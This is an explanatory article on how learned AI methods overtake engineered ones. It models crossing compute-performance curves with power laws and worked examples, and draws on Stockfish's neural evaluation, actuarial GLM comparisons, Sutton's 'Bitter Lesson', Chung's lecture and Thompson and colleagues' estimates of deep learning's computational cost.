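# When learned methods overtake engineered ones: the model of crossing compute-performance curves

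## What it means for one method's curve to cross another's

In August 2020 the open-source chess program Stockfish added a neural network for evaluating positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reported that the network was more than 80 Elo points (the rating scale of chess) stronger than the program's older evaluation function, which experts had written by hand. Stockfish 16.1, released some years later, removed the handwritten function.

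In several fields of AI, learned methods have overtaken engineered ones. One model of this reversal plots each method's performance as a curve against the resources it uses. The learned method starts out worse, improves faster as its resources grow, and at some point passes the engineered one. An engineered method gets most of its knowledge of the task from people, who write it in as rules, features, equations or a hand-chosen model. A learned method gets most of its knowledge by fitting a flexible model to data. The two differ only in degree. The developers of the chess program Stockfish tuned its handwritten evaluation function by playing test games, and the designers of the neural network that later replaced that function chose the network's inputs and layout. The assumptions that designers build into a method are called its structure, or in the technical literature its inductive bias.

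A learning curve plots a method's performance against the amount of training data. A compute-performance curve plots it against the computation used in training or operation. Two methods' curves cross at the amount of data or compute where the methods perform equally, and beyond that point the method that was worse performs better. Researchers have studied such crossings, sometimes called the "scissor effect", since the 1970s, according to the survey *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021).

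A method can move along its curve, when it gets more data or compute but otherwise stays the same, or its whole curve can shift, when someone changes the method so that the same resources produce a better result. Stockfish's network did both. It moved along its curve as its training data grew from millions of evaluated positions for the first version to more than 100 billion for Stockfish 18. Its curve shifted as the developers changed the network's architecture, which had reached its eighth version by Stockfish 16.1.

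### Error, slope, offset and floor

The vertical axis usually shows error on examples the method has not met before: the share of images it labels wrongly, say, or a loss, which is a score that grows as predictions get worse. Lower is better, so the curves run downhill and overtaking means passing underneath. Both axes are normally logarithmic, so that each equal step multiplies a quantity by the same factor. On such a log-log plot a power law is a straight line, and a power law with a floor is the standard formula for these curves:

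E = f + a·C^(−b)

E is the error and C is the resource, either data or compute. The floor f is the error that remains however large C gets. The offset a sets the height of the curve above the floor, and the slope b sets how fast that height shrinks as C grows. To halve its error above the floor, a method needs about ten times the resource if b = 0.3 and about a thousand times the resource if b = 0.1.

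Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, gave the formula much of its credibility. They trained neural networks on growing portions of data for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and found power laws in all four, with slopes between 0.07 and 0.35, where most earlier theory had predicted 0.5 or 1. They also enlarged the networks as the data grew. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters (adjustable numbers) stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, while larger ones kept improving. A method's curve is therefore normally the envelope of its best versions. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) builds its compute curve this way, keeping only the lowest loss at each level of compute.

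The formula summarizes measurements. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls it a local empirical model because different ranges of the same curve can have different slopes. Viering and Loog call power laws only a good candidate. They report a study of decision trees on 121 datasets in which an exponential fitted best in 64 cases and a power law with a floor fitted best in 13.

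The floor is also hard to estimate, and the slope depends on it. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits one set of language-model results twice and gets a slope of 0.067 without a floor and 0.120 with one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that leaving out the floor changes the slope by nearly a factor of two for six models in the Pythia family. Comparing two published slopes therefore means little unless both fits treated the floor the same way.

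### Where two power laws meet

Take a learned method L and an engineered method E, both without floors. Their errors are a_L·C^(−b_L) and a_E·C^(−b_E). At the crossing point C* the two are equal:

a_L·C*^(−b_L) = a_E·C*^(−b_E)

Dividing both sides by a_E and multiplying by C*^(b_L) collects the resource on one side:

C*^(b_L − b_E) = a_L/a_E

and taking the root gives

C* = (a_L/a_E)^(1/(b_L − b_E)).

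Suppose the learned method has a worse offset, a_L = 10 against a_E = 1, but a better slope, b_L = 0.3 against b_E = 0.1. Then the curves cross at C* = 10^(1/0.2) = 100,000 units of compute.

| Resource (units) | Error of the engineered method | Error of the learned method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.26 |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

At 1,000 units, the learned method makes two and a half times the error of the engineered one, so someone comparing them there might reasonably drop it. At ten million units, the engineered method would need 10,000 times as much of the resource to match the learned method's error. The exponent in the formula for the crossing contains the difference between the slopes, so a small mistake in either slope can move the crossing a long way. The offsets depend on the unit of measurement (rows or thousands of rows,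 for example), but the crossing stays at the same real quantity whichever unit is used. A floor that both methods share doesn't change the formula, because it cancels out.

### Three ways of crossing

In the textbook case, two curves cross because their slopes differ, and a recent set of measurements comes close to this. Richman (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*, predicted how often motor-insurance customers make claims, using between 202,000 and about four million policy records. His engineered method was the generalized linear model (GLM), which insurers traditionally use to set tariffs. A modeller chooses the rating factors and any interactions between them, and fits only the coefficients to the data. Richman compared the GLM with learned methods, including a plain feed-forward neural network. At 202,000 records the GLM had the lower error, 0.29343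 against the network's 0.29424 on a standard loss for counts. The network had the lower error at 404,000 records, 0.29267 against 0.29284, and at four million, 0.29058 against 0.29200. By interpolation, the curves cross near 350,000 records. Richman's fitted slopes, which assume the same floor on the loss for both methods, are 0.091 for the GLM and 0.246 for the network.

The location of that crossing is uncertain. The gaps are a fraction of one per cent, and the network's figure at each data size is the best of several network sizes as judged on the test data, which makes the network look slightly better than it is. Richman checked how much results varied randomly between training runs only for the two leading methods at each data size, and these two methods were never the leading pair. The wider gap at four million records is harder to attribute to chance.

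Curves with equal slopes can also cross if the engineered method has the higher floor. Let both have slope b, and let f_E and f_L be their floors. Setting the errors equal gives the crossing point C* = ((a_L − a_E)/(f_E − f_L))^(1/b). With b = 0.2, offsets a_L = 2 and a_E = 1, and floors f_L = 0 and f_E = 0.1, the crossing again falls at 100,000 units. Both methods reduce their avoidable error at the same proportional rate, but the engineered one has less left to remove. Hand-written rules that leave out part of the problem would behave like this.

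Measured curves do not always show which of the two mechanisms is at work. The slope of Richman's GLM falls from 0.122 over the three smallest samples to 0.041 over the three largest, so a straight line fits it poorly. Refitting his six published GLM values with their own floor, at 0.2918, matches each value to within 0.00003 and gives a slope of about 0.7, far steeper than the one he fitted to the network. On that reading, the GLM quickly learns all it can and then stops improving. Six points are too few to settle the matter, but they do show that the learned method's steeper slope can be an artefact of the assumed floor.

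Some learned methods are useless up to some threshold and improve quickly after it. Hestness and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell 1,000 kinds of object apart. With fewer than about 25 pictures of each kind, the networks did no better than guessing, which means an error of 99.9 per cent. Beyond that, the error fell as a power law with slope 0.309. If that law held exactly from the threshold on, a hand-built classifier with a fixed error of 50 per cent would keep its lead until the network had about 235 pictures of each kind. Testing the network after training it on 20 pictures of each kind, and again after 25, would have given no sign that it would improve.

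In *LCDB 1.1*, a database of learning curves on tabular data, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) found sudden drops in error in real curves for small neural networks. They knew of no earlier examples outside theory and toy problems. In about 14 per cent of their curves, performance either got worse with more data at some point or did not show steadily diminishing returns. They also tried a common shortcut for choosing among methods, which tests all of them on small samples and drops the weakest before moving to larger ones. The shortcut picked the best method less often when the curves crossed frequently.

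How sudden a jump in performance looks depends partly on the metric. Richman's review of the literature contrasts Wei and colleagues (2022), who reported abilities that language models displayed only above a certain size, with Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), who argued that many such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and smooth out under graded measures. Rescaling a metric without changing the order of scores changes the shape of both curves but not the point where they cross. That point can move, however, if the new metric weighs mistakes differently. For example, the image classifiers of Hestness and colleagues had a slope of 0.309 when only the network's first guess counted and 0.488 when any of its first five guesses could be correct.

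Curves that are parallel, with the same slope and the same floor, never cross. The ratio of the two methods' errors above the floor is a_L/a_E at every scale, so the method that starts behind stays behind, and the formula for C* divides by zero. Hestness and colleagues found near-parallel curves when they compared learned methods with each other. Two different designs of language model had almost the same slope, about 0.066, and a better training procedure for another model lowered its whole curve by about 5 per cent. They did not test engineered methods, so their result does not show whether learned and engineered curves are parallel.

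A method's compute-equivalent gain over another is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. We find it by reading from each curve the compute needed to reach a given error. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), for example, one model design needs 2.2 times the compute of another to match its loss at a marked point. The gain is the same everywhere if the curves are parallel and have no floors, so a single number describes the better method's advantage. If the curves cross, the gain shrinks to one at the crossing and then favours the other method, so we can infer little about other scales from a gain measured at one.

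### What the horizontal axis measures

"More resources" can mean more training data, training compute or compute per use, or the passing of years. The same two methods' curves can cross at different points on these axes, or cross on one axis but not another.

Many engineered systems use no training data, so their learning curves are horizontal lines. Any learned method whose floor lies below such a line will cross it given enough data. That is a much weaker achievement than overtaking a method that also improves with data. The GLM is a fairer comparison on this axis because it fits its coefficients to data.

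The same insurance models compare differently when performance is plotted against training compute instead of data. One pass through the full dataset takes the GLM about 3 billion arithmetic operations and Richman's largest feed-forward network about 15 trillion, or 5,000 times as many. The network is ahead from roughly 350,000 records onward, but the GLM is the best choice at the lowest compute budgets. Once the GLM has fitted its few hundred coefficients to all the records, more compute doesn't improve it.

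For a chess program, compute per use is the compute spent on each move. Stockfish's two evaluations, a neural network and a handwritten function, make a good test because both ran inside the same search. Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* puts the network version's speed at more than 50 million positions a second, half that of the version without it. The network's judgement of each position was good enough to make up for the positions it never reached. In 60,000 games on one processor thread with ten seconds a side, plus a small increment per move, the network version finished 93 Elo points ahead. In 40,000 games with eight threads and twice the time, it finished 89 ahead. Sixteen times the compute hardly changed the gap, so extra compute per move within that range does not explain how the network overtook the handwritten function.

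The relative slopes of two methods' curves also depend on which kind of compute is plotted. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) compares two learned recommenders and finds that the newer one's slope is 3.09 times as steep against training compute and 3.52 times as steep against compute in operation.

Most people who say that learning "overtook" hand-building have calendar time in mind as the axis. If the two methods in the worked example have 1,000 units today and the budget doubles every year, they will reach the crossing at 100,000 units in 6.6 years. This assumes that nobody improves either method in the meantime, which is never true in practice. *SF wiki exploration*, a forum copy of Stockfish's documentation and so a weak source, puts the handwritten function about 250 Elo points behind by the time it was removed from the code in August 2023,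 up from 80 or 90 three years earlier. Those three years also brought more training data, new architectures and other changes, and we can't separate their effects using the dates alone.

There are three competing views of why learned methods overtake engineered ones. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end because computation keeps getting cheaper. Neil Thompson and colleagues hold that flexible models do overtake expert-built ones, but that the computation required rises steeply with each improvement. The third view, for which Brooks's *A Better Lesson* is a starting point, is that better human ideas about how to build learning systems mattered more than compute did.

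## The view that growing compute carries learned methods past engineered ones

Sutton argues that because computation has become exponentially cheaper for decades, a method that can turn extra computation into better results improves even if nobody changes it. He thinks most researchers have worked as if the computation available to them would stay constant, in which case building in knowledge of the task is one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and he thinks that only making use of it matters in the long run.

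Sutton's essay gives no rate, but in his *Stanford CS25* lecture, Hyung Won Chung reads from one of Sutton's plots that a given sum of money buys about ten times as much computation every five years. At that rate, with a constant budget, a method with a slope of 0.3 halves its error above the floor every five years, while a method with a slope of 0.1 takes fifteen years. Over a three-year project, compute only quadruples, which cuts the steeper method's error by about a third. A researcher who could halve that error with well-chosen rules would do better to write them, and could publish before the learned method caught up.

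Sutton observes that researchers have historically often tried to build knowledge into their systems, which always helps in the short term and pleases the researcher. In the long run, he says, this approach plateaus and even inhibits further progress, and the breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning.

The claim that engineered methods plateau is about the shape of a curve. It implies that they have a high floor or a shallow slope, which researchers can test by measuring engineered systems on faster hardware. The claim that engineered methods inhibit progress is mostly about people. Researchers who spend time on one approach have less for the other, and they become attached to the approach they have invested in. Sutton gives only one reason that concerns the method itself, which is that human knowledge tends to complicate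 a system in ways that make it less able to use more computation.

### Chess, Go, speech and vision

The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, with special hardware and software. Researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of chess were dismayed. They said that brute force might have won this time, but it was not a general strategy and people did not play that way. Sutton notes that learning played no big part in the program, so its victory was not a case of a learned method overtaking an engineered one. He counts search as a general method alongside learning, and argues that methods that can use more computation win over methods that can't. By that standard, even a program written entirely by hand can win if it searches. The chess program Stockfish switched to a neural network a year after Sutton's essay, and that switch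 is a much closer match to the model of crossing curves.

Go followed the same course about twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge of the game to avoid search, and according to Sutton that effort proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search effectively at scale. Self-play also mattered, because a program could play against itself to learn a value function, which estimates how good a position is. Self-play fits Sutton's argument especially well because the program generates its own training data, so more computation also produces more data.

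Go followed chess by two decades, even though the price of computation fell equally for both games. This makes it hard to date a crossover from that price. The task must therefore have a large effect on where the curves cross, and Sutton's essay offers no way to calculate that effect.

Sutton cites a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which model speech probabilistically as the output of a chain of unseen states. The statistical methods used much more computation and won. Decades later, deep learning displaced them, using even less human knowledge, even more computation and huge training sets.

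Early work in computer vision looked for edges, generalized cylinders (solid shapes that approximate the parts of an object) or SIFT features (hand-designed descriptions of small patches of an image). Sutton writes that researchers have discarded all of this and that modern networks keep only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. But convolution is also built-in structure, since it applies the same small filter everywhere in the image on the designers' assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. So the method that won in vision still had some structure, though less than its rivals, and elsewhere in the essay Sutton lists symmetries among the things that designers should not build in. Among his critics, Brooks replies that learned methods move human ingenuity elsewhere instead of removing it, and Michael Nielsen quotes scientists who found built-in symmetries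 essential.

Sutton chose four fields in which general methods had already won, and he does not discuss fields where built-in knowledge kept its lead. His examples show that such reversals happen, but not how often. He also does not give a slope or a crossing point for any of them.

### Chung's three curves

Chung, then a research scientist at OpenAI, drew the curves in an April 2024 lecture on how to predict where AI research is heading. He began by dropping a pen. Many forces act on it, but gravity dominates, so we can ignore the air and still predict the fall. He argued that the dominant force in AI is the falling cost of computation, and that computation gets cheaper faster than researchers get better. Much of the dispute over past crossovers depends on that comparison, but Chung offered no measure of how fast researchers improve. In his abstract for Stanford's course page, he calls his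 view of the history "highly-opinionated".

Chung's figure plots "performance of some kind" against compute. A method with more structure starts higher but levels off, and a method with less structure, which hardly works at first, eventually passes it. Chung then added a curve for a method with even less structure, which takes off only with much more compute, and a dotted line marking the compute that researchers have today.

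Three power laws show a similar pattern. In the table, the engineered method from the earlier worked example is the one with more structure, and the learned method is the one with less. The table also includes a third method with an offset of 1,000 and a slope of 0.5.

| Compute (units) | Error with more structure | Error with less structure | Error with even less structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.26 | 31.6 |
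| 100,000 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 3.16 |
| 10 million | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 10 billion | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 trillion | 0.063 | 0.0025 | 0.0010 |

Chung draws two inferences from his figure. One is that the best amount of structure depends on the compute available now. With ten million units, the method with less structure is the right choice, because the method with even less makes four times as many errors. If compute grows tenfold every five years, the most general method would take fifteen years to catch up, and Chung says researchers can't wait indefinitely for it. He advises them to add the structure they need and remember to remove it later. In his experience they rarely remove it, because they can publish a paper for adding clever structure but not for taking it out. Martin (2025) applies the same advice to software built on language models, which improve so quickly that added structure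 soon gets in the way.

The idea of trading structure against compute is older than the lecture. *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020), a blog post, holds performance fixed and plots the compute a method needs against the structure built into it. At one extreme, an infinitely wide neural network can learn any function with almost no structure, but it needs infinite computation. At the other, a designer could write the right answer for every input into a table. The author guesses that, between these extremes, the compute required falls exponentially as structure increases. If so, removing each piece of structure multiplies the compute required by the same factor, and exponentially growing compute would let designers remove structure at a steady pace. The author calls this a "spherical cow" model, a drastic simplification, and admits having no strong evidence for it.

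Chung also infers that what is better in the long run "almost necessarily looks worse now". This is true of any two methods whose curves have yet to cross, but not of improvements in general. The better training procedure that Hestness and colleagues tested lowered a model's whole curve, so adopting it helped immediately. Many methods that look worse today will also still look worse with a thousand times the compute.

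### How far the drawing rests on evidence

Chung presents the figure as a graphical version of Sutton's lesson, without fitting it to measurements or putting numbers on it. *On Scaling & Compression*, a set of slides for a summer school on computer vision, uses the same three curves with axes labelled only "Compute" and "Performance". The slides suggest real methods for the curves by noting that transformers, which have less built-in structure than convolutional networks, now match or outperform them on images. Adding Sutton's account of vision gives a sequence of three: hand-designed features, then convolutional networks, then transformers. Neither source plots these three methods against compute.

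Chung's example is the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into a sequence of pieces and lets each piece draw on others through a mechanism called attention. The original 2017 design, the encoder-decoder, has one stack of layers for the input and another for the output. The later decoder-only design uses a single stack for both. Chung considers the older design more structured and asks whether its extra assumptions still make sense.

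One assumption is that input and output differ enough to need separate parameters. That suited translation, where one stack could handle English and the other German. At Google, Chung and his colleagues trained models of both designs to follow instructions, using 1,832 academic tasks. They spent 99 per cent of their time on the decoder-only models and about three days on the encoder-decoder models, yet the encoder-decoder models improved much more. Chung's hypothesis is that the tasks happened to match the assumption because they had long inputs and short answers, which are easier to grade. In a chat, the answers are long and each one becomes part of the next input, so separate parameters no longer make sense.

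This explains well how an assumption goes out of date, but growing compute wasn't the cause. The assumption stopped fitting because people began to use the models for something else. An encoder-decoder with a thousand times the compute would have the same mismatch.

Another of the encoder-decoder's assumptions, two-way attention, fits the model better. It lets each word of the input draw on the words after it as well as those before. Chung recalls that it raised scores on a question-answering test by perhaps 20 points in 2018. With much larger models, he and his colleagues found that it made little difference, as we would expect if scale replaces structure. He calls this evidence "highly anecdotal", and he also has a practical reason for dropping two-way attention, which is that it makes a chat model process the whole conversation again at every turn. It is also unclear whether dropping it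 removes structure, because designers then impose a different restriction by preventing each word from using later ones. Without some way to measure structure, the order of the curves in Chung's figure depends partly on judgement.

### Sutton's later qualifications

Large language models have made Sutton's lesson harder to apply, because they use enormous amounts of computation but learn almost everything from people, mainly by predicting human-written text. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called it an interesting question whether they are a case of the bitter lesson at all. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to perform much better and supersede them, which would make language models another example of methods that rely on human knowledge being overtaken. He was more guarded when he lectured at MIT in May 2026. The Tech's *Richard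 Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we just have to see" whether this happens.

In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls language models a positive example of his lesson because they allowed enormous scaling, and a negative one because the supply of human text will eventually hold them back. Both judgements are reasonable, but together they make the lesson hard to test, because it would seem confirmed whether language models keep improving through scaling or are replaced by something less dependent on human knowledge.

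The limit on text also exposes a gap in the argument from cheap computation. More compute moves a method along its curve only if the method has enough data to use it. In Go, self-play supplied the data. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, argues that the comparison with games fails for language, because human knowledge is a large part of what a language model has to represent. She says computers can generate extra examples of what a summary looks like, but not the facts that go into it. Sutton also rejects synthetic data, arguing that any simulated world is tiny next to the real one. Rogers concludes that language models can't avoid depending on people, while Sutton concludes that machines should learn by acting in the world and observing what happens.

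He has also narrowed his objection to built-in knowledge. He had already granted in the 2019 essay that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other". He told Patel that in every past case researchers could have started with human knowledge and then scaled up, and that nothing in principle made this a bad plan. He said it has always turned out badly in practice, and speculated that this is because people get locked into their approach. At MIT he predicted that future textbooks will advise building in "some good domain knowledge". These remarks make his case depend more on researchers' habits than on the plateau, since a system that began with human knowledge and went on learning could avoid the plateau.

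Sutton accepts complicated designs if they scale with computation. He told Sequoia Capital that AI needs "fancy algorithms" of this kind, and he has proposed one himself. *The Oak Architecture*, NeurIPS's abstract of a talk he gave in 2025, describes an agent that learns a separate learning rate for each of its learned weights and builds up abstractions in a five-step cycle. The design includes no knowledge about chess or speech, so it passes Sutton's test. It looks less general by Chung's test, which counts modelling assumptions and "fancier math" as structure. A method can therefore be general by one test but not by the other, and evidence that one kind of structure plateaus doesn't necessarily apply to the other kind. Oak can't yet provide evidence of its own. Sutton told his MIT audience that he had no large-scale demonstration, mainly because reliable continual learning, in which a network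 keeps learning without losing what it knew, remains unsolved.

Patel asked Sutton whether the lesson would still apply once machines do the research. Sutton answered that it was an empirical observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

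## The view that flexible models overtake, but at a steep computational price

Sutton's argument depends on computation getting cheaper, but he doesn't say how much computation each improvement requires. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues tried to measure this. They argue that flexible models overtake expert-built ones because they can fit almost any pattern, but that this same ability makes them need extremely large amounts of computation. They conclude that deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) can't keep improving in the same way for long. They support this with a small simulation, a theoretical bound and a survey of published results. In 2022 they revised the paper with more data, and several of its main numbers changed.

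### A simulated expert and its flexible rivals

The simulation uses linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of variables. Only ten of the 1,000 candidate variables affect the outcome, which also includes random noise. The oracle model uses the ten relevant variables. The expert model represents a specialist who is almost right, so it uses nine of them and one irrelevant variable. The flexible model uses all 1,000 and fits their weights by least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors. The regularized model also starts with all 1,000 but uses the Lasso, which penalizes non-zero weights and so sets most of them to zero. Thompson and colleagues treat the regularized model as a stand-in for a neural network because the usual way of training neural networks has a similar restraining effect.

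They scored each model by how close its predictions came to those of the true weights, averaging over 1,000 runs. The flexible model needed 1,500 observations to do as well as the oracle did with 15. Regularization cut this to 175. The regularized model did worse than the expert at first but overtook it with enough data.

The first of these numbers follows from the error of least squares, which falls roughly as √(d/n), where d is the number of variables and n the number of observations. Two models therefore do equally well when they have the same number of observations per variable, and 15 observations for 10 variables is the same ratio as 1,500 for 1,000. The Lasso's error falls as √(s·log(d)/n), where s is the number of variables that matter. The 1,000 candidates enter this formula only through their logarithm, which is about 7, so the regularized model needs a modest multiple of the oracle's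 data. In the simulation it needed about 12 times as much.

The expert's error stops falling because no amount of data can make up for the variable the expert leaves out. Standard regression theory gives the exact average squared error of the three least-squares models. The table below lists these errors in units of the noise variance, assuming that the missing variable adds as much variance to the outcome as the noise does.

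| Observations | Oracle | Expert | Flexible, without regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.50 | 6.00 | no unique fit |
| 100 | 0.11 | 1.22 | no unique fit |
| 1,500 | 0.007 | 1.01 | 2.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.005 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

Even without regularization, the flexible model passes the expert just before 2,000 observations. If the missing variable adds only a tenth as much variance, the crossing moves to about 10,900. The less an expert has overlooked, the longer the expert's lead lasts. It would be hard to calculate the crossing in advance, because anyone who knew how much the missing variable mattered could add it to the model.

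The flexible model's error never gets as low as the oracle's, because both errors fall with the same power of n. The flexible model passes the expert only because the expert's error cannot fall below a floor. In this simulation, therefore, whether a learned method overtakes an engineered one depends on whether the engineers have left something out.

Thompson and colleagues chose conditions that make the crossing certain. Their expert never notices the missing variable, whereas a real one might look at the errors and revise the model. The conditions also favor the regularized model, because all the relevant variables are among its candidates, their effects add up, and the Lasso's built-in assumption that most variables don't matter is correct. This assumption is a form of structure that reduces the data the model needs to match the oracle by nearly nine-tenths.

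### The same models plotted against computation

Thompson and colleagues also plotted the four models' performance against the computation they use, and the flexible ones fare worse here than when compared by data. A rough measure of computation is the number of observations times the number of variables, which is the work of going through the data once. To reach the performance in question, the oracle needs 15 × 10 = 150 steps, the flexible model 1.5 million and the regularized model 175,000. The regularized model needs 12 times the oracle's data but nearly 1,200 times its computation. It still has to consider all 1,000 weights, even though it sets most of them to zero, and the usual procedures for fitting a Lasso go through the data many times.

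The regularized model also overtakes the expert model later on this axis. When the two have the same data and the same error, the regularized model has used about 100 times as much computation, because it has 1,000 variables and the expert model has ten. Using that extra computation to train the expert model on more data would barely help, because its error is already close to its floor. So the curves still cross, but the expert model leads over a range of budgets 100 times as wide as the range of data sizes over which it leads.

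### Why the price rises with the fourth power

The simulation keeps the number of candidate variables at 1,000, but neural networks have grown along with their data. NoisyStudent, the best image classifier when Thompson and colleagues wrote, had 480 million parameters for the 1.2 million labelled images in the ImageNet benchmark. They cite evidence that networks benefit from having more parameters than training examples, and infer that the number of parameters must grow with the data.

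Deriving their bound on the compute needed to improve performance takes three steps. Let performance P be one divided by the root-mean-square error, so that halving the error doubles P.

1. Statistical theory says that this error can in general fall no faster than 1/√n. Performance therefore grows at best as √n, and the data needed grow as n ∝ P².
2. If the number of parameters p grows in proportion to the data, then p ∝ P² as well.
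3. The cost of training is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples, so C ∝ p·n ∝ P² · P² = P⁴.

Halving the error thus takes four times the data, four times the parameters and 16 times the computation. Under this bound, error falls at best as C^(−1/4) on a compute-performance curve, a slope of 0.25.

The argument depends on the number of parameters growing in proportion to the data, but the parameters need not outnumber the examples. A network that kept to one parameter for every twenty examples would follow the same law. The choice of error measure matters more. Squared error falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, so the same steps give a second-power bound instead of a fourth-power one. In their revision, Thompson and colleagues extend the fourth-power bound to other measures that converge as 1/√n, and say these include the most popular training losses.

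Error in real networks usually falls more slowly than 1/√n. If it falls as n^(−β), the exponent relating compute to error reduction becomes 2/β. Hestness and colleagues measured slopes of 0.309 for image classification and about 0.066 for language modelling, which give exponents of 6.5 and 30. A small difference in how fast a method learns from data therefore greatly changes the compute needed for each improvement.

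### Exponents from a thousand papers

To find out how much computation improvements had required in practice, Thompson and colleagues reviewed 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, machine translation and named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organizations in a text). Most of the papers contained little information about computation. The main result is based on 51 models tested on ImageNet, which requires sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, and the estimates for the other tasks are based on 13 to 33 models each.

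For ImageNet, a line fitted to the logarithm of the error rate against the logarithm of the operations in one pass through the network had a slope of −0.11. This means that computation grows with about the ninth power of performance, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 13.9 for the exponent. Halving the error therefore takes about 500 times the computation, with a range of 130 to 15,000 times across the interval. Computation explained 43 per cent of the variance in performance.

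For the other tasks they had to use a cruder measure, the "hardware burden", which multiplies the number of processors by their speed and running time. This gave an exponent of 7.7 for question answering and about 50 for each of the remaining three. With an exponent of 50, cutting the error by a tenth takes nearly 200 times the computation.

The revision covers 1,527 papers, and many of its exponents are different.

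| Task and measure of computation | Exponent in 2020 | Exponent in 2022 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, operations | 9 | 12.1 (10.6 to 14.1) |
| ImageNet, hardware burden | 14 | 10.8 (9.5 to 12.3) |
| Question answering, hardware burden | 7.7 | 10.5 (8.3 to 14.3) |
| Object detection, hardware burden | about 50 | 16.0 (13.0 to 21.3) |
| Named-entity recognition, hardware burden | about 50 | 37.2 (20.4 to 200) |
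| Machine translation, hardware burden | about 50 | no reliable estimate |

The two operation counts for ImageNet are not quite comparable, because the revision counts all the operations in training instead of those in a single pass. The large drop from 50 to 16 for object detection suggests that the early estimates for the smaller samples were little more than guesses. The ImageNet estimate is more reliable, since its exponent is far above 4 in both editions and computation explains 71 per cent of the variance in the revision.

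Even for ImageNet, the exponent depends on how you fit the line. Thompson and colleagues predicted error from computation and then inverted the slope. Predicting computation from error would have given an exponent of about 3.9 (0.43/0.11) from the same 51 models, because the slopes of the two fits multiply to the share of variance explained. When both quantities contain random scatter, the true relationship should lie between the two fits. Some scatter in the computation figures is likely, since papers report them so patchily. The 2020 data are therefore compatible with an exponent not far above the theoretical minimum. For the 2022 data, the same calculation gives a narrower range of 8.7 to 12.1, which is still steep.

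### Whose curve the survey measured

Each point in the survey is a different model, often from a different research group and year, so the line through the points mixes movement along a curve with shifts of the curve. To separate them, Thompson and colleagues added the year to the regression, which explained another 12 per cent of the variance. Three years of better methods were equivalent to a tenfold increase in computation, a compute-equivalent gain of a little over a factor of two per year. The estimated dependence on computation hardly changed. They warn that the gain may apply less to the best models than to the rest, and that finding better methods may itself take more computation.

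Other researchers measure slopes by training one design at several sizes. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *[Preprint] The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) harshly criticized the paper's first edition for leaving this work out, and was not impressed by the later attempt to address it. In the revision, Thompson and colleagues reply that such experiments miss any innovation the experimenters did not try. They also argue that the experiments can make a method's slope look too good. For example, if removing one operation made a model useless, its error would fall sharply when that operation was added back, so the model would seem to scale very well, but this would not show how it would perform with more operations.

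Thompson and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with NASNet, a family of image classifiers with a reported exponent of 5.3. Extending that curve to the computation used by one of the largest vision models gives a predicted error of 6.85 per cent, more than two percentage points better than any real system at the time. They take the absence of such a NASNet as a strong hint that the family doesn't scale that well. It is only a hint, because they cite no one who trained a NASNet that large. EfficientNet, another family, offers better evidence that the shallow slope is not just a product of mixing models from different years. It is at or near the best known performance for most amounts of computation, and its exponent of 12.3 almost matches the 12.2 they find for the field on the same measure.

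If a researcher measures a learned method's slope by shrinking a good model, the slope may come out too steep and the predicted crossing with the engineered method too early.

### The road to 5 per cent error on ImageNet

In 2020 the lowest error rate on ImageNet was 11.5 per cent. Thompson and colleagues extended their fitted curves to estimate what reaching 5 per cent would take. The power law gave 10^19 gigaflops, or 10^28 arithmetic operations, at a cost of about $100 billion. They also tried an exponential curve, on which each tenfold increase in computation adds a fixed amount to performance. It gave 10^27 gigaflops, at a cost of $10^19. The two curves fitted the existing data about equally well, but their estimates differed by a factor of 100 million for an error rate a little less than half the 2020 figure.

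The power-law projection is about 100,000 times the computation that the same fit gives for the 2020 record. This increase matches the exponent of 14 from the hardware measure, which is based on 13 models. The better-supported exponent of 9 would have given an increase by a factor of about 1,800. Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay these sums. They offered the projections to show how much more efficient hardware and methods would have to become.

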